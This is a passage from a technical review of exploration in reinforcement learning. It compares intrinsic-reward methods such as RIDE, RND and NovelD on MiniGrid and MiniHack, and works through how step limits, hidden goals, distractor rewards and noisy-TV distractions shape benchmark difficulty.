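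Raileanu and Rocktäschel also trained agents without task reward in a chain of ten rooms, with 200 steps per episode. When the maze was the same in every episode, RIDE reached the tenth room, the count bonus and RND the ninth, and a curiosity bonus based on prediction errors the sixth. When the maze changed each episode, RIDE still explored every room, but the count bonus reached only the fourth, RND the third, and the curiosity bonus the second. A random agent never left the first room.

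When the layout of an ObstructedMaze task was fixed, the count bonus, RND and even IMPALA, a plain learner similar to PPO, could solve it. When the layout changed, IMPALA learned nothing. Unless the fixed maze was unusually easy, a random agent should find the goal about as often in either case. The plain learner therefore seems to fail because it can't learn enough from a few successes when each one happens in a different maze.

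Several experiments suggest that the episodic part of the bonus accounts for much of these methods' success. In the E3B paper, Henaff and colleagues removed the episodic counts from RIDE, NovelD and AGAC (which rewards a policy for differing from an imitator of itself), and all three stopped learning. Zhang and colleagues found that adding the first-visit rule to RND improved it, though not to NovelD's level.

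An episodic bonus never runs out, however, so it can distort the final policy. Zhang and colleagues criticise RIDE because its agent can keep earning a bonus for opening doors no matter how well it knows the task. Raileanu and Rocktäschel present this as an advantage, since the agent still has a signal to follow after 100 million steps. NovelD's bonus shrinks as RND's error shrinks, so the agent eventually learns from the task's reward alone.

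### Are episodic counts enough?

The episodic count has given mixed results when used alone. Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested RIDE with only the count, $1/\sqrt{N_e}$, and it solved none of their tasks. Ramesh and colleagues used the same formula and solved two MultiRoom tasks, one with seven rooms and one with twelve. The two groups counted different things and scaled the bonus differently.

According to Ramesh and colleagues, RIDE counts views of the whole grid, which also change when the agent turns or picks something up. They themselves counted only the agent's position. Suppose the agent enters a new cell and turns three times. If the count includes direction, each turn produces a new state, and the three turns pay 3, as much as walking into three new cells. With position counts they pay

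$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt3} + \frac{1}{\sqrt4} \approx 1.8$$

so walking on is clearly better. Position counts are thus well suited to MultiRoom, where the agent mainly has to get far from the start. They would be less useful in KeyCorridor, because picking up a key doesn't change the agent's position.

The difference in scale is larger. Raileanu and Rocktäschel gave the count the weight $\beta$ that they had tuned for RIDE, which was 0.1 or 0.5 depending on the task. Ramesh and colleagues searched between 0.0005 and 0.01 and chose 0.005, which is 20 to 100 times smaller. RIDE can use a large weight because it multiplies the count by the change in the embedding, which is usually small. The bare count lacks this factor, so it needs a smaller weight. In the twelve-room maze, a successful agent visits about 100 states. At a weight of 0.5, the first visits to those states give a total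 bonus of 50, while the goal gives a reward of at most 1 and ends the episode, which cuts off any further bonus. The agent therefore has little reason to reach the goal. At a weight of 0.005, the total bonus for the same visits is 0.5.

Scale is therefore probably the main reason the count failed in the RIDE experiment, but neither team varied the two factors separately, and the teams used different base learners. Other results support the idea that counts can work when tuned. Agents using Henaff and colleagues' first-visit position counts earned between 0.78 and 0.98 in the lava rooms, and the count baseline of Jiang and colleagues, whose weight they also tuned, solved some of the mazes. But that baseline did much worse than NovelD on the harder mazes, which suggests that counts alone are not enough there.

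It can be hard to tell what an experiment counted. Henaff and colleagues' E3B paper describes AGAC as counting full observations, while Ramesh and colleagues describe it as counting positions. This choice can determine which tasks a method solves. On MiniHack, NovelD solved a MultiRoom task but failed one called Freeze when it counted positions, and did the reverse when it counted messages. It failed both when it counted full observations, because each observation includes a clock that makes it unique.

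### Counts that come from the simulator

A MiniGrid agent sees at most a 7 by 7 patch, but many of the results above rely on a bonus computed from the agent's true position or a view of the whole grid. Ramesh and colleagues object that this gives the agent exact visit counts from the simulator, when estimating those counts is part of what makes a partially observable task hard. They also see no good way to obtain such counts without a simulator.

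To see how much the counts matter, NovelD and AGAC were tested without them, alongside RND and RC-GVF, on six tasks. Without the counts, AGAC succeeded only on the easier of the two ObstructedMaze tasks, where all four methods did about equally well. RC-GVF did best on the smaller MultiRoom and KeyCorridor tasks. All four struggled on the harder task in each family, but with the counts restored, NovelD and AGAC solved those too.

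Ramesh and colleagues then computed RC-GVF's bonus from a panoramic view, which joins what the agent would see facing each of the four directions, while the policy still acted on the normal view. With this change, RC-GVF matched the methods that use counts on five of the six tasks, failing only on the harder ObstructedMaze. RND with the same panorama still struggled on the harder tasks, so the wider view alone doesn't explain the improvement. The panorama does add information, though a robot could get it by turning around or carrying more cameras.

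Replacing the counts is difficult because a familiar observation can occur in an unfamiliar situation. Ramesh and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of alternating blue and white tiles that ends in several consecutive blue tiles. The agent sees only the tile it is standing on. RND gives no bonus at the end because the agent has seen blue tiles before, while RC-GVF's bonus rises sharply. In the corridor task, a bonus based only on the current view could treat the second corridor as already visited if it looks like the first. HyperX avoids this by measuring the novelty of the agent's belief as well as its position.

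How serious the objection is depends on what the experiment is meant to show. The counts affect only the reward during training, so the finished policy doesn't need them. Researchers who train in a simulator and only want a good policy can reasonably use them. But a result that depends on them doesn't show that an agent can judge novelty from its own observations.

In MiniGrid the agent could also keep position counts itself. Moves are deterministic, the agent knows its compass direction, and it can see whether the cell ahead is blocked, so it can work out its position relative to its starting cell, which is all an episodic count needs. This wouldn't work for a robot whose wheels slip, because small errors would add up.

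### When a bonus doesn't help

A bonus can only help if the agent has trouble finding reward without it. On the first level of Super Mario, Raileanu and Rocktäschel found that plain IMPALA learned about as good a policy within a million steps as the agents with bonuses. The curiosity bonus slowed learning and worsened the final result. Jiang and colleagues changed three robot-arm tasks to give reward only on success, and plain PPO still did well. It also did well when they rewarded a simulated running robot only for reaching a target speed, and bonuses brought no significant improvement. They concluded that such tasks are unsuitable for comparing exploration methods.

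The same was true of many Atari games. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) summarises an earlier comparison by Taiga and colleagues, in which none of four methods, including RND and approximate counts, did better than epsilon-greedy across the Atari benchmark. Montezuma's Revenge is an exception, but the kind of bonus matters. The game is the same in every episode, and Henaff and colleagues (2023) found that RND did well on it while E3B did poorly.

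Bonuses can also interfere with each other. When Ramesh and colleagues added episodic counts to RC-GVF, the combined agent could solve the twelve-room MultiRoom task from the normal view, but it did worse than an agent that used only the counts.

The form of the observation also affects how well a bonus works. Kayal and colleagues compared four kinds of bonus on MiniGrid. With the usual compact encoding of the grid, a global state count explored best. When the agent received colour images instead, they had to count hashed versions of the images, and performance fell sharply. An entropy bonus, which is undirected, was less affected, although it wasn't always the best choice.

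## How do hidden and rare goals make exploration matter?

A task that random movement already solves can't show whether an exploration bonus helps. To make exploration matter, a designer has to slow a random explorer down much more than a directed one. Designers usually do this by hiding the goal, but that may have very little effect, depending on how far away the goal is, what stands in the way, how much the agent can see and how many steps it has.

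### Step limits

In the corridor task, the random walk takes $(2K-1)L^2$ steps on average, which is $L$ times the worst case of a systematic search, however many corridors there are. Without a step limit, both agents always find the goal, but the random walk takes longer. With a step limit, the random walk is more likely to run out of time before finding it.

The table shows how often three agents find the goal in four corridors of ten cells. The middle agent forgets which corridors it has tried.

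| Step limit | Random walk | Random corridor, walked to its end | Systematic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6% | 44% | 50% |
| 70 | 12% | 68% | 100% |
| 350 | 41% | 99% | 100% |
| 700 | 63% | almost 100% | 100% |

A time limit of 70, the worst case for systematic search, separates the agents best. Even a perfect searcher sometimes fails with less time, while more time lets the other agents catch up. This limit also tests memory, because the forgetful agent has time for exactly four tries and misses on all of them with probability $(3/4)^4$, or about 32%.

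Longer corridors widen the gap between the random walk and systematic search. When the limit equals the worst case for systematic search, the random walk succeeds 21% of the time for $L=5$, 12% for $L=10$ and 5% for $L=20$. Adding more corridors doesn't have this effect, since for $L=10$ the random walk succeeds 7% of the time with two corridors and 11% with eight.

A 12% success rate is poor, but it gives a learning agent plenty of reward to learn from, so at this size the task requires search within an episode but not directed exploration during training. The corridors must be much longer for the task to require both. With four corridors of 100 cells and a limit of 700 steps, the random walk finds the goal in about one episode in 13,000, while a systematic search still always finds it.

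### Goals outside the view

A purely random policy ignores what it sees, so a wider view doesn't help it. A fairer comparison is an agent that wanders at random until the goal comes into view and then walks straight to it, which a learner can pick up without any memory. If the agent can see $v$ cells down a corridor, it only has to go $m = L - v$ cells in to check it. The wandering agent then needs on average

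$$2(K-1)Lm + m^2 + v$$

steps, and the systematic one at most $2(K-1)m + L$. For four corridors of ten cells:

| Cells visible ahead | Wandering agent (average) | Systematic search (worst case) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 70 | 10 |
| 6 | 262 | 34 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 132 | 22 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

MiniGrid's default view reaches six cells ahead, so an agent at a junction can see to the end of every corridor of six cells or fewer by turning to face it.

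A grid world may restrict the agent's view and still require little memory or exploration. *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested six MiniGrid tasks with the usual 7 by 7 view, and agents without memory could solve five of them. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), the agent sees a 5 by 5 patch of a 7 by 7 grid and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. The ball is often out of sight, but a random policy still succeeds on 14% to 16% of the maps.

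The size of the agent's view matters more when the agent has to leave a good place to check on a better one. In *Forager* (2026), an agent collects mushrooms that grow back, and the valuable morels grow in a separate region. With a large enough view, DQN, a standard learning algorithm, forages almost optimally. It does worse as the view shrinks, and at the smaller sizes it collects mostly oyster mushrooms and rarely visits the morels. With a small view, it would have to learn to make trips to the morels just to see whether they had grown back.

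Changing how much of the grid the agent sees can also change the input format. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) compares MiniGrid's default view with a 5 by 5 view and with the full grid, and notes that the full grid also switches from the agent's own frame of reference to a fixed one. A difference in score may therefore come partly from that switch.

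### Distance and narrow passages

Narrow doorways, like long corridors, slow a random explorer far more than a directed one. An agent that picks one of four directions at random, and stays put when it hits a wall, leaves a 7 by 7 room on average 28 steps after entering if one whole side is open. If the only exit is a single cell, the average is 196 steps, because there are a seventh as many ways out. A directed agent that has seen the doorway loses at most a few steps by detouring to it.

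*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) uses several layouts built around such bottlenecks. In one of them, Two-Rooms, a single cell joins two 7 by 7 rooms. By the same calculation, a random agent standing just inside the exit of the first room needs 396 steps on average to enter the second.

Pratticò and colleagues use Middle Room as their main test layout. The agent starts in a central room connected to the surrounding rooms by single-cell corridors. There are 129 states, but an episode lasts 15 steps, so the agent can visit at most 16 of them. The layout therefore tests whether a policy reaches different parts of the grid over many episodes. If the goal moved to a random cell every episode, no agent could find it reliably. They describe their grids as fully observable, although the observation does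 not show where the goal is.

The paper that introduced ROVER trained agents in Middle Room without any task reward to see where each exploration method would lead them. Random network distillation and four other established methods reached different rooms at different times, but their policies often concentrated on one region at a time. ROVER, which trains the policy to spread its time evenly over the states it can reach, kept covering the rooms it had already found. In a separate test in a chain of rooms, a standard learner starting from scratch did much worse as the goal was placed further away, while one that started from ROVER's policy was barely affected.

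A layout without bottlenecks can make directed methods look bad. In a U-shaped maze with continuous movement, a random policy covered 76% of the cells, which left directed methods little room to improve on it. Random network distillation covered 48% when the agent received its position and velocity, and 24% when it received images. ROVER covered 83% and 81%, respectively.

### Positions redrawn each episode

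A goal that never moves is hidden only until the agent has found it a few times. MiniHack's key-and-door task has several versions, which let you see what each design choice adds. According to the *KeyRoom* documentation, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a staircase. In the simplest version, all three are always in the same places in a 5 by 5 room. In the next version, their places change every episode. Another version has a 15 by 15 room, and in the dark versions the agent can't see the key until it stands next to it.

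In *MiniHack the Planet*, Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues (2021) tested IMPALA, which has no exploration bonus, and agents with the RND and RIDE bonuses. All three solved the small room with random positions, but none solved the large one. Random positions therefore don't make a small room hard, even for a learner that explores by chance. Samvelyan and colleagues interpret the failure in the large room as a sign that the methods don't generalise at scale. But the large room has nine times the area, which also makes the first reward much harder to reach, so the comparison doesn't show which problem stopped the agents.

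*TRACED* (2025) evaluates agents in SmallCorridor and LargeCorridor, two benchmarks similar to the corridor task. The goal can be in any of the corridors, and the agent sees only a 5 by 5 patch.

### Keys, boxes and blocked doors

Suppose that in the corridor task a key lies at the end of one corridor and a locked chest at the end of another. A random walk takes 700 steps on average to find the key, 100 to return to the junction and 700 to find the chest, for a total of 1,500. A systematic agent's worst case is 90 steps, when the key is in the last corridor it searches. The ratio of the random walk's average to the systematic agent's worst case therefore rises from 10 to about 17. Needing the key first widens the gap because the systematic agent remembers where the chest is if it finds it before the key, and can go straight back to it.

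MiniGrid's KeyCorridor works this way, with a key and a locked door. The text instruction gives no clue to where the key is, according to Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page. Ramesh and colleagues add that the key is behind closed but unlocked doors. Of the six tasks in *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning*, only KeyCorridor needed memory.

The step limits in these tasks leave time for many wrong turns. Raileanu and Rocktäschel give 270 steps for one of the smaller KeyCorridor tasks and 576 for a version of ObstructedMaze. The tasks are hard mainly because of the sequence of things the agent must do.

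ObstructedMaze adds boxed keys and blocked doors one at a time, and its versions are named for the obstacles they include. Jiang and colleagues explain that the "h" in "2Dlhb" stands for a hidden key and the "b" for a blocking ball. The largest versions place these obstacles in half or all of a 3 by 3 maze of rooms. Each added obstacle requires the right action in the right place, and a random agent facing a closed box has only a one in seven chance of opening it at each step.

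Prerequisites also give a directed agent something to aim for before it sees a reward. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) tested agents on a KeyCorridor with 5 by 5 rooms, which gives no reward for picking up the key. They judged that random exploration was unlikely ever to see a reward there. An agent with a novelty bonus did better than an epsilon-greedy agent, and their own method did best. When the agent reaches an unusually novel state, their method identifies the few features that made it novel and trains a skill to reproduce them.

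### A goal that looks like any other cell

A designer can also leave the goal unmarked. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) uses a maze in which the agent observes only which of the four neighbouring cells are walls. Some cells are reward dispensers, which look like empty cells but give a reward of 100 with a fixed probability $\theta$ whenever the agent is on them. Each step onto an empty cell gives a reward of −1, and each bump into a wall gives −10.

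An unmarked dispenser that gives a reward only sometimes takes longer to find, because one visit without a reward doesn't rule a cell out. At $\theta = 0.75$, such a visit cuts the odds that the cell is a dispenser by three quarters. At $\theta = 0.1$ it cuts them by only a tenth, so the agent needs seven such visits to halve them.

Aslanides and colleagues gave some of their agents the map and a belief over where the dispenser is. As one of these Bayesian agents searches, its belief shifts towards the cells it has not visited, so it keeps moving deeper into the maze. Thompson sampling did worse in the 10 by 10 maze because it picks one possible location, goes there and waits, which wastes time unless $\theta$ is very low. It also planned only six steps ahead, so it did nothing useful if the chosen location was further away.

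When the dispenser always gave a reward, an agent that tested the simplest hypotheses first beat the Bayesian agent. Under the simplest hypotheses, the dispenser was near the start, so this agent checked the nearby cells thoroughly, while the Bayesian agent often went deep into the maze and left nearby cells unchecked. The order in which an agent searches therefore matters, even when every location is equally likely to hold the dispenser. These experiments compare planning agents only with each other, not with random movement, so they don't show how difficult the maze is to explore.

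### Hard to reach and rarely presented

A goal can also be rare because the environment seldom offers it. *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) introduces Zipf's Gridworld, which has 20 fixed maps, each with nine rooms and 20 objects. In each episode the environment picks a map and a target object and shows the agent a picture of the target. The agent gets a reward for touching the target, and touching any other object ends the episode.

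The environment draws the map of rank $x$ with probability proportional to $1/x^2$, so the most common map appears in 63% of episodes and the four rarest together in 0.7%. Targets within a map follow a similar law. If the exponent is the same, one of the four rarest targets appears on one of the four rarest maps in about one in 18,000 episodes, and the rarest target appears on the rarest map in about one in 400,000.

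IMPALA scored 0.85 in training, 0.69 when all maps and targets were equally likely, and 0.24 on the rarest ones. Most training episodes are common cases, so the training average can be high even when the agent fails on rare ones.

If the environment presents a goal with probability $p$ and the agent reaches it with probability $q$, the agent waits $1/(pq)$ episodes on average for its first success. Better exploration can raise $q$ but not $p$, so even an agent that always reached the target would wait about 400,000 episodes for its first reward from the rarest combination.

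Chan and colleagues found support for this view in a 3D room where the frequency of objects is similarly skewed. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning to walk to a named object, and a classifier, which doesn't explore, to say whether the object was on the left or the right. On rare objects the agent scored 0.66 and the classifier 0.64, so the difficulty seems to be learning from few examples. Chan and colleagues suggest that exploration strategies might still help by making agents prefer rare objects. That could work where the agent chooses what to interact with, but in Zipf's Gridworld the environment sets the target.

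### How hidden goals go wrong

A short step limit can make the result depend on luck. With a limit of 40 steps in the corridor task, the best possible agent succeeds half the time, and over 100 episodes its success rate varies by about five percentage points from chance alone. The same happens when a goal can be anywhere in a large grid and the agent has no time to search it all. If goals follow a rule that the agent can learn, such as "goals are at dead ends", skill still affects the result.

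The rule must also hold in the test. *Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models* (Zhou, 2026) uses a small grid where the goal is in one of four corners and the agent has 50 steps. Without obstacles, the agent can visit all four corners in at most 16 moves from anywhere between them. Zhou trained agents with the goal in three of the corners and tested them with it in the fourth. Success fell from 87% to 80% for the best of the four main methods and from 79% to 51% for the worst. The agents had enough time to check every corner, so they had probably learned that the fourth wasn't worth checking.

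Chan and colleagues point out that the objects in Zipf's Gridworld never move, so an agent can succeed by memorising one sequence of actions for each map and target. In their tests, an agent without memory scored 0.77 over all maps and targets, compared with 0.69 for the standard agent with memory.

**A shaped reward reveals where the goal is.** If the designer adds a reward for getting closer to the goal, the agent can tell after one step into a corridor whether it is the right one. With four corridors of ten cells, the worst case for a systematic agent falls from 70 steps to 16, and the task hardly tests search any more.

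**A language model can guess from an object's name what it is for.** *WATERFALL* (2026) randomises its layouts and changes familiar tasks so that language models can rely less on what they have memorised. In one cross-shaped grid, a locked door, a fire and an enemy block the way to the goal in random order, and a key, a bucket and a sword lie in the other arms. The model has to search for the bucket, but it can guess that the bucket puts out the fire. If the names were invented and the pairings arbitrary, it would also have to find out which of the six possible matchings of objects to obstacles is right.

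### Choosing the size, view and step limit

For a corridor-style task, you can work out the dimensions before training anything:

1. Choose how often a wandering agent may succeed. With four corridors and the tightest fair limit, it succeeds about 21% of the time if it has to go $m=5$ cells in to see the goal, 12% for $m=10$ and 5% for $m=20$.
2. Find out how many cells $v$ the agent sees ahead, and make the corridors $L = m + v$ cells long.
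3. Set the step limit to $(2K-1)m + v$, the worst case for a systematic search, and add the turns if turning takes a step.
4. Redraw the goal's corridor every episode, with equal probabilities unless rare goals are part of the test.
5. If you add doorways, keys or unmarked goals, write a systematic searcher for the new task, set the limit to its worst case and measure how often the wandering agent succeeds.

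For four corridors, MiniGrid's default view and a target of 5%, this gives corridors of 26 cells and a limit of 146 steps, or 153 with turns. If the agent could see only one cell ahead, corridors of 21 cells would be enough.

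## How do distractor rewards make exploration matter, and how do they mislead it?

A distractor reward is easy to find and draws the agent away from a better reward, so an agent that stops exploring after its first success never learns what it missed. The distractor can be a small reward near the start or a penalty on the way to a larger reward, and both mislead agents that explore too little. It can also be meaningless novelty, such as a flickering screen, which misleads agents that explore on purpose because it keeps giving them an exploration bonus despite having no value in the task.

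### A small reward near the start

In MiniHack's *MazeExplore*, the agent goes through a small random maze to a staircase, which it can take for a reward of 1. A second random maze leads to a room with apples worth 0.5 each, and the best plan is to eat them and then walk back to the stairs. The hard version enlarges both mazes. In the mapped versions the agent sees the layout of the whole grid, but it can't see the apples until it enters their room. Samvelyan and colleagues modelled the task on Apple-Gold, a maze from *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2019).

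Whether the detour is worth taking depends on the discount factor. If $n$ apples lie $d$ steps beyond the stairs, an agent standing at the stairs gets a return of 1 by taking them immediately, or $0.5n\gamma^d + \gamma^{2d}$ by fetching the apples first. At $\gamma = 0.99$, one apple justifies a detour of at most 24 steps each way, and two apples justify at most 47. An agent that takes the stairs immediately may therefore be acting optimally under its training discount.

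A simpler layout shows how a distractor misleads random exploration. Put the agent on a line, with a distractor worth $r$ at $a = 2$ steps to its left and a goal worth $R$ at $b = 10$ steps to its right. Either reward ends the episode, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Walking straight to the goal is worth $\gamma^b R$ and walking straight to the distractor is worth $\gamma^a r$, so the goal is the better choice when

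$$\frac{R}{r} > \gamma^{-(b-a)} = 0.99^{-8} = 1.08$$

Now suppose the agent picks its next step by the value of random play afterwards, as GORP does with one step of lookahead. Let $V(x)$ be the value of random play at $x$ cells to the right of the start. Between the two rewards,

$$V(x) = \frac{\gamma}{2}\big(V(x-1) + V(x+1)\big)$$

Both $e^{\theta x}$ and $e^{-\theta x}$ solve this equation if $\cosh\theta = 1/\gamma$, which gives $\theta \approx 0.142$. Fitting a combination of the two to $V(-a) = r$ and $V(b) = R$ gives

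$$V(x) = \frac{r \sinh((b-x)\theta) + R \sinh((a+x)\theta)}{\sinh((a+b)\theta)}$$

At the start the agent goes right if $V(1) > V(-1)$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$V(1) - V(-1) = \frac{2\sinh\theta\,\big(R\cosh(a\theta) - r\cosh(b\theta)\big)}{\sinh((a+b)\theta)}$$

so the agent heads for the goal only if

$$\frac{R}{r} > \frac{\cosh(b\theta)}{\cosh(a\theta)} = \frac{2.19}{1.04} = 2.10$$

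This condition gets easier to meet with each step to the right and harder with each step to the left, so the agent never turns back. If the goal is worth 1.5 times as much as the distractor, the agent still walks to the distractor.

| Steps to the goal | Goal is the better choice above $R/r$ = | Random play's values favour it above $R/r$ = |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.03 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 2.10 |
| 20 | 1.20 | 8.25 |
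| 40 | 1.47 | 141 |

Each extra cell of distance to the goal raises the first threshold by about 1% and the second, over long distances, by about 15%. The second rises faster because a random walk takes so many steps to reach a distant goal that discounting removes most of its value. With the goal 20 steps away and worth eight times as much as the distractor, the misled agent gets about 15% of the return it could have had.

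Searching further ahead narrows the gap between the two thresholds slowly. With the goal 10 steps away, searching exhaustively for five steps before switching to random play lowers the second threshold from 2.10 to 1.69. The thresholds meet only when the search covers all 10 steps, which means comparing 1,024 action sequences.

The distance to the goal does no harm by itself, though. Without a discount, $\theta$ is zero, both cosines are 1 and the agent goes right whenever $R > r$, which is the correct rule. You can also see this directly. Random play ends at one reward or the other, and it reaches the goal first with probability $(x+a)/(a+b)$, so

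$$V(x) = r + (R - r)\,\frac{x+a}{a+b}$$

which rises steadily towards the goal if the goal is worth more. The distractor misleads random play only if time costs something.

A penalty of $c$ per step is one way to make time matter. The walk lasts $(x+a)(b-x)$ steps on average, and the same comparison shows that the values under random play favour the goal when $R - r > c(b^2 - a^2)$. The correct rule is $R - r > c(b-a)$, so the margin required under random play is $a+b$ times too large, here $96c$ instead of $8c$. A deadline can distort the values more. If the episode ends after ten steps, just enough to reach the goal, and there is no discount or step penalty, the correct rule is again $R > r$. But only one random path in 1,024 reaches the goal in time, and the values under random play favour going right only if the goal is worth more than 210 times the distractor.

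You can build a task that punishes reliance on random play by choosing $R/r$ between the two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the agent is right to take the distractor.

### What a learner does once it has found the distractor

All this assumes that the agent keeps estimating the values of a random policy. Real learners act on what they have learned, which makes the problem worse. On the line, a random agent reaches the goal before the distractor in one episode out of six. An epsilon-greedy agent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that has found only the distractor, and now prefers left in every cell, steps right with probability 0.05. It reaches the goal first about once in six trillion episodes. VariBAD similarly got stuck at the first goal of the three-room grid.

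In the chain task from *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021), the agent can stop in any of nine states and take a small distractor reward, or move on for no immediate reward and receive 1 at the end. The designer sets the small reward so that stopping at once is worth a fraction $\beta$ of the best possible return. Moving on is therefore always best, but policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, drift towards stopping because that reward comes sooner. At $\gamma = 0.99$, moving on from the first state has a higher value than stopping under random play only if $\beta$ is below about 0.17.

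An agent that explores randomly at a fixed rate can reach a distant, valuable reward, but it also wanders away from it at the same rate. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) calculates the best rate for such an agent. Except in extreme cases, the expected return has two peaks, one at no exploration and one at an intermediate rate. Because the agent keeps wandering away, never exploring is the best fixed policy when the reward is too small or too far. Between those extremes, the best rate rises with distance.

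This kind of failure is easy to mistake for a badly designed reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool with a 5 by 5 grid, a goal worth 10 at eight steps and two pits at four steps. Students set the pits' reward to +5 and watch the agent enter them. With the tool's discount of 0.95 and small step penalty, a pit is worth about 4.0 from the start and the goal 6.4, so the agent has explored too little. If the students set the pits' reward to +20, entering a pit becomes the best policy. The agent behaves identically in both cases, and only a comparison with the optimal policy shows whether the exploration or the reward is at fault.

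Collecting some distractor rewards also uses up items the agent needs later. In Guo and colleagues' example from Montezuma's Revenge, the player can spend two keys on nearby doors for small rewards and then has none for the doors at the bottom that finish the level. Methods that replay the agent's highest-scoring past episodes make this worse, because those are the episodes in which it spent the keys. Guo and colleagues instead keep the best route to each region the agent has reached, even if the route earned little. In its exploring mode, the agent picks a stored state with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ counts visits to that region, follows the route there and then acts at random. The agent spends a smaller share of episodes in this mode as training continues.

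### Penalties on the way to a larger reward

An agent can also learn to avoid what it needs to explore. *Goal cycle environments*, a web page by Kamal Ndousse, describes a 13 by 13 grid with three goal tiles and 11 obstacles in random places. The agent gets a reward the first time it steps on a goal tile, and another each time it moves on to the next tile in a hidden cyclic order. It gets a penalty, whose size the designer sets, for stepping on a tile out of order. The tiles look the same, so the agent has to step on them to learn the order, and even the best policy makes a mistake while doing so in half of all episodes.

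In the standard setting of *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), each reward is 1 and the penalty is 1.5. An agent that has stepped on its first tile and guesses between the other two earns $(1 - 1.5)/2 = -0.25$ on average. If it keeps guessing at every move, its total over 16 visits averages −2.75. An agent that remembers the outcome of its first guess knows the order from then on, and its total averages 14.75. But an agent early in training hasn't yet learned to use its memory this way, so goal tiles give it a negative reward on average and it learns to avoid them. If the penalty is below 1, guessing has a positive average reward, so the agent no longer learns to avoid the tiles.

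The experiment in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* fits this account. The grid also contained expert agents that novices could follow. Without a penalty, novices had no reason to learn from the experts and found their own way to play. With the penalty, exploring alone lost enough reward that following the experts became the better strategy.

Earlier examples had the same structure, such as the small penalty for leaving the path in MysteryPath and the negative cells in Dark Treasure Rooms. But penalties don't always stop an agent. In the One-Way grid from *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024), the agent has to walk over clouds that each give a reward of −0.1 to reach a coin worth 1, while easier coins give 0.1. All six exploration methods, including epsilon-greedy, learned to reach it fairly quickly. The grid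 is fixed and small enough for a table of values, and exploration started fully random, so the agents got past the clouds before they settled on a smaller coin.

### Novelty that means nothing

Exploration bonuses help an agent get past small rewards and small penalties, because it can still earn bonuses for reaching new states beyond them. But a bonus is itself a reward, and some parts of an environment can supply it forever. In the standard example, known as the noisy-TV problem, the agent finds a television showing static. Every frame is new and unpredictable, so an agent rewarded for novelty or for prediction error keeps watching.

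Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, separate uncertainty due to ignorance, which more data reduces, from uncertainty due to randomness in the environment, which it doesn't. A bonus works if it depends only on ignorance, but prediction error includes both. They also distinguish a television that is already on from one whose noise the agent can trigger by pressing a button, a difference that matters for the defences below. Thrun and Moller's competence map, which sends the agent where its model makes large errors, would lead it to either television.

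*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) added a "noisy TV" to one room of a four-room grid maze, an extra number in the observation that was redrawn at every step. PPO with an RND bonus spent two to four times as much of each episode in that room as SGCRL, which trains the agent to reach one fixed goal state. RND's coverage looked much higher, at 0.91 of all states against 0.36, because each noise value counted as a separate state. Success rates fell by about 11% for RND and 8% for SGCRL, a small difference. The maze has only 371 states even with the noise, so the noise can stop being novel.

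*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) tests agents in the Random Disco Maze, a 21 by 21 maze that is generated anew for each episode. Every piece of wall takes one of five random colours at every step. Just 20 pieces of wall have about 95 trillion possible colourings, so the agent practically never sees the same screen twice. Walking into a wall ends the episode, and there is no task reward. Agents with an RND bonus learned to avoid the walls and then did little more, because they could keep earning the bonus by stepping back and forth between two cells as the colours changed.

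The Never Give Up agent explored the maze properly, much like a depth-first search, following each branch to the end and then backtracking, often by dozens of steps. Its bonus compares the current screen with earlier ones in the episode, using a network trained, as in RIDE, to identify the agent's last action. That task does not require the network to represent the wall colours. With an untrained network instead, the agent behaved much as it did with RND.

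### Distractor objects

Ordinary objects can distract an agent too. In *Don't Do What Doesn't Matter*, Seurin, Strub and colleagues (2021) started with a four-room version of MiniGrid's MultiRoom that all their methods could solve. They then added one random object, three objects, or enough to fill the rooms without blocking the way. The agent doesn't need these objects, but it can pick them up and move them, and each new arrangement is a new state. In a maze with 50 free cells, three different objects have 117,600 possible arrangements. Every method got worse as the number of objects grew. RND and state counts declined the most, and RIDE declined less.

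Seurin and colleagues' own method, DoWhaM, was the only one that reached the exit consistently in the fullest rooms. It counts actions instead of states. For each action $a$ it records how often the agent used it, $U(a)$, and how often it changed anything, $E(a)$. An action that changes the state earns

$$\frac{B(a)}{\sqrt{N_e(s')}}, \qquad B(a) = \frac{\eta^{\,1 - E(a)/U(a)} - 1}{\eta - 1}$$

where $N_e(s')$ counts visits to the new state in this episode and $\eta$ is a constant. With $\eta = 10$, an action that works 1% of the time has $B = 0.97$ and one that works 90% of the time has $B = 0.03$. The agent therefore gets a large bonus for opening a door and very little for walking. Without any task reward in a KeyCorridor maze, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and picked up the ball in 7% of episodes, while the others did so in fewer than 0.6%. As the agent handles more objects, picking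 things up becomes less rare and earns less, which probably explains why the crowded rooms didn't trap it.

DoWhaM fails when the environment contains a television whose screen changes at every step. Every action then appears to have an effect, so $E(a)/U(a)$ goes to 1 and the bonus disappears. Seurin and colleagues suggest the remedy used in Never Give Up, a network that filters out what the agent can't affect.

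### Noise that the agent can switch on

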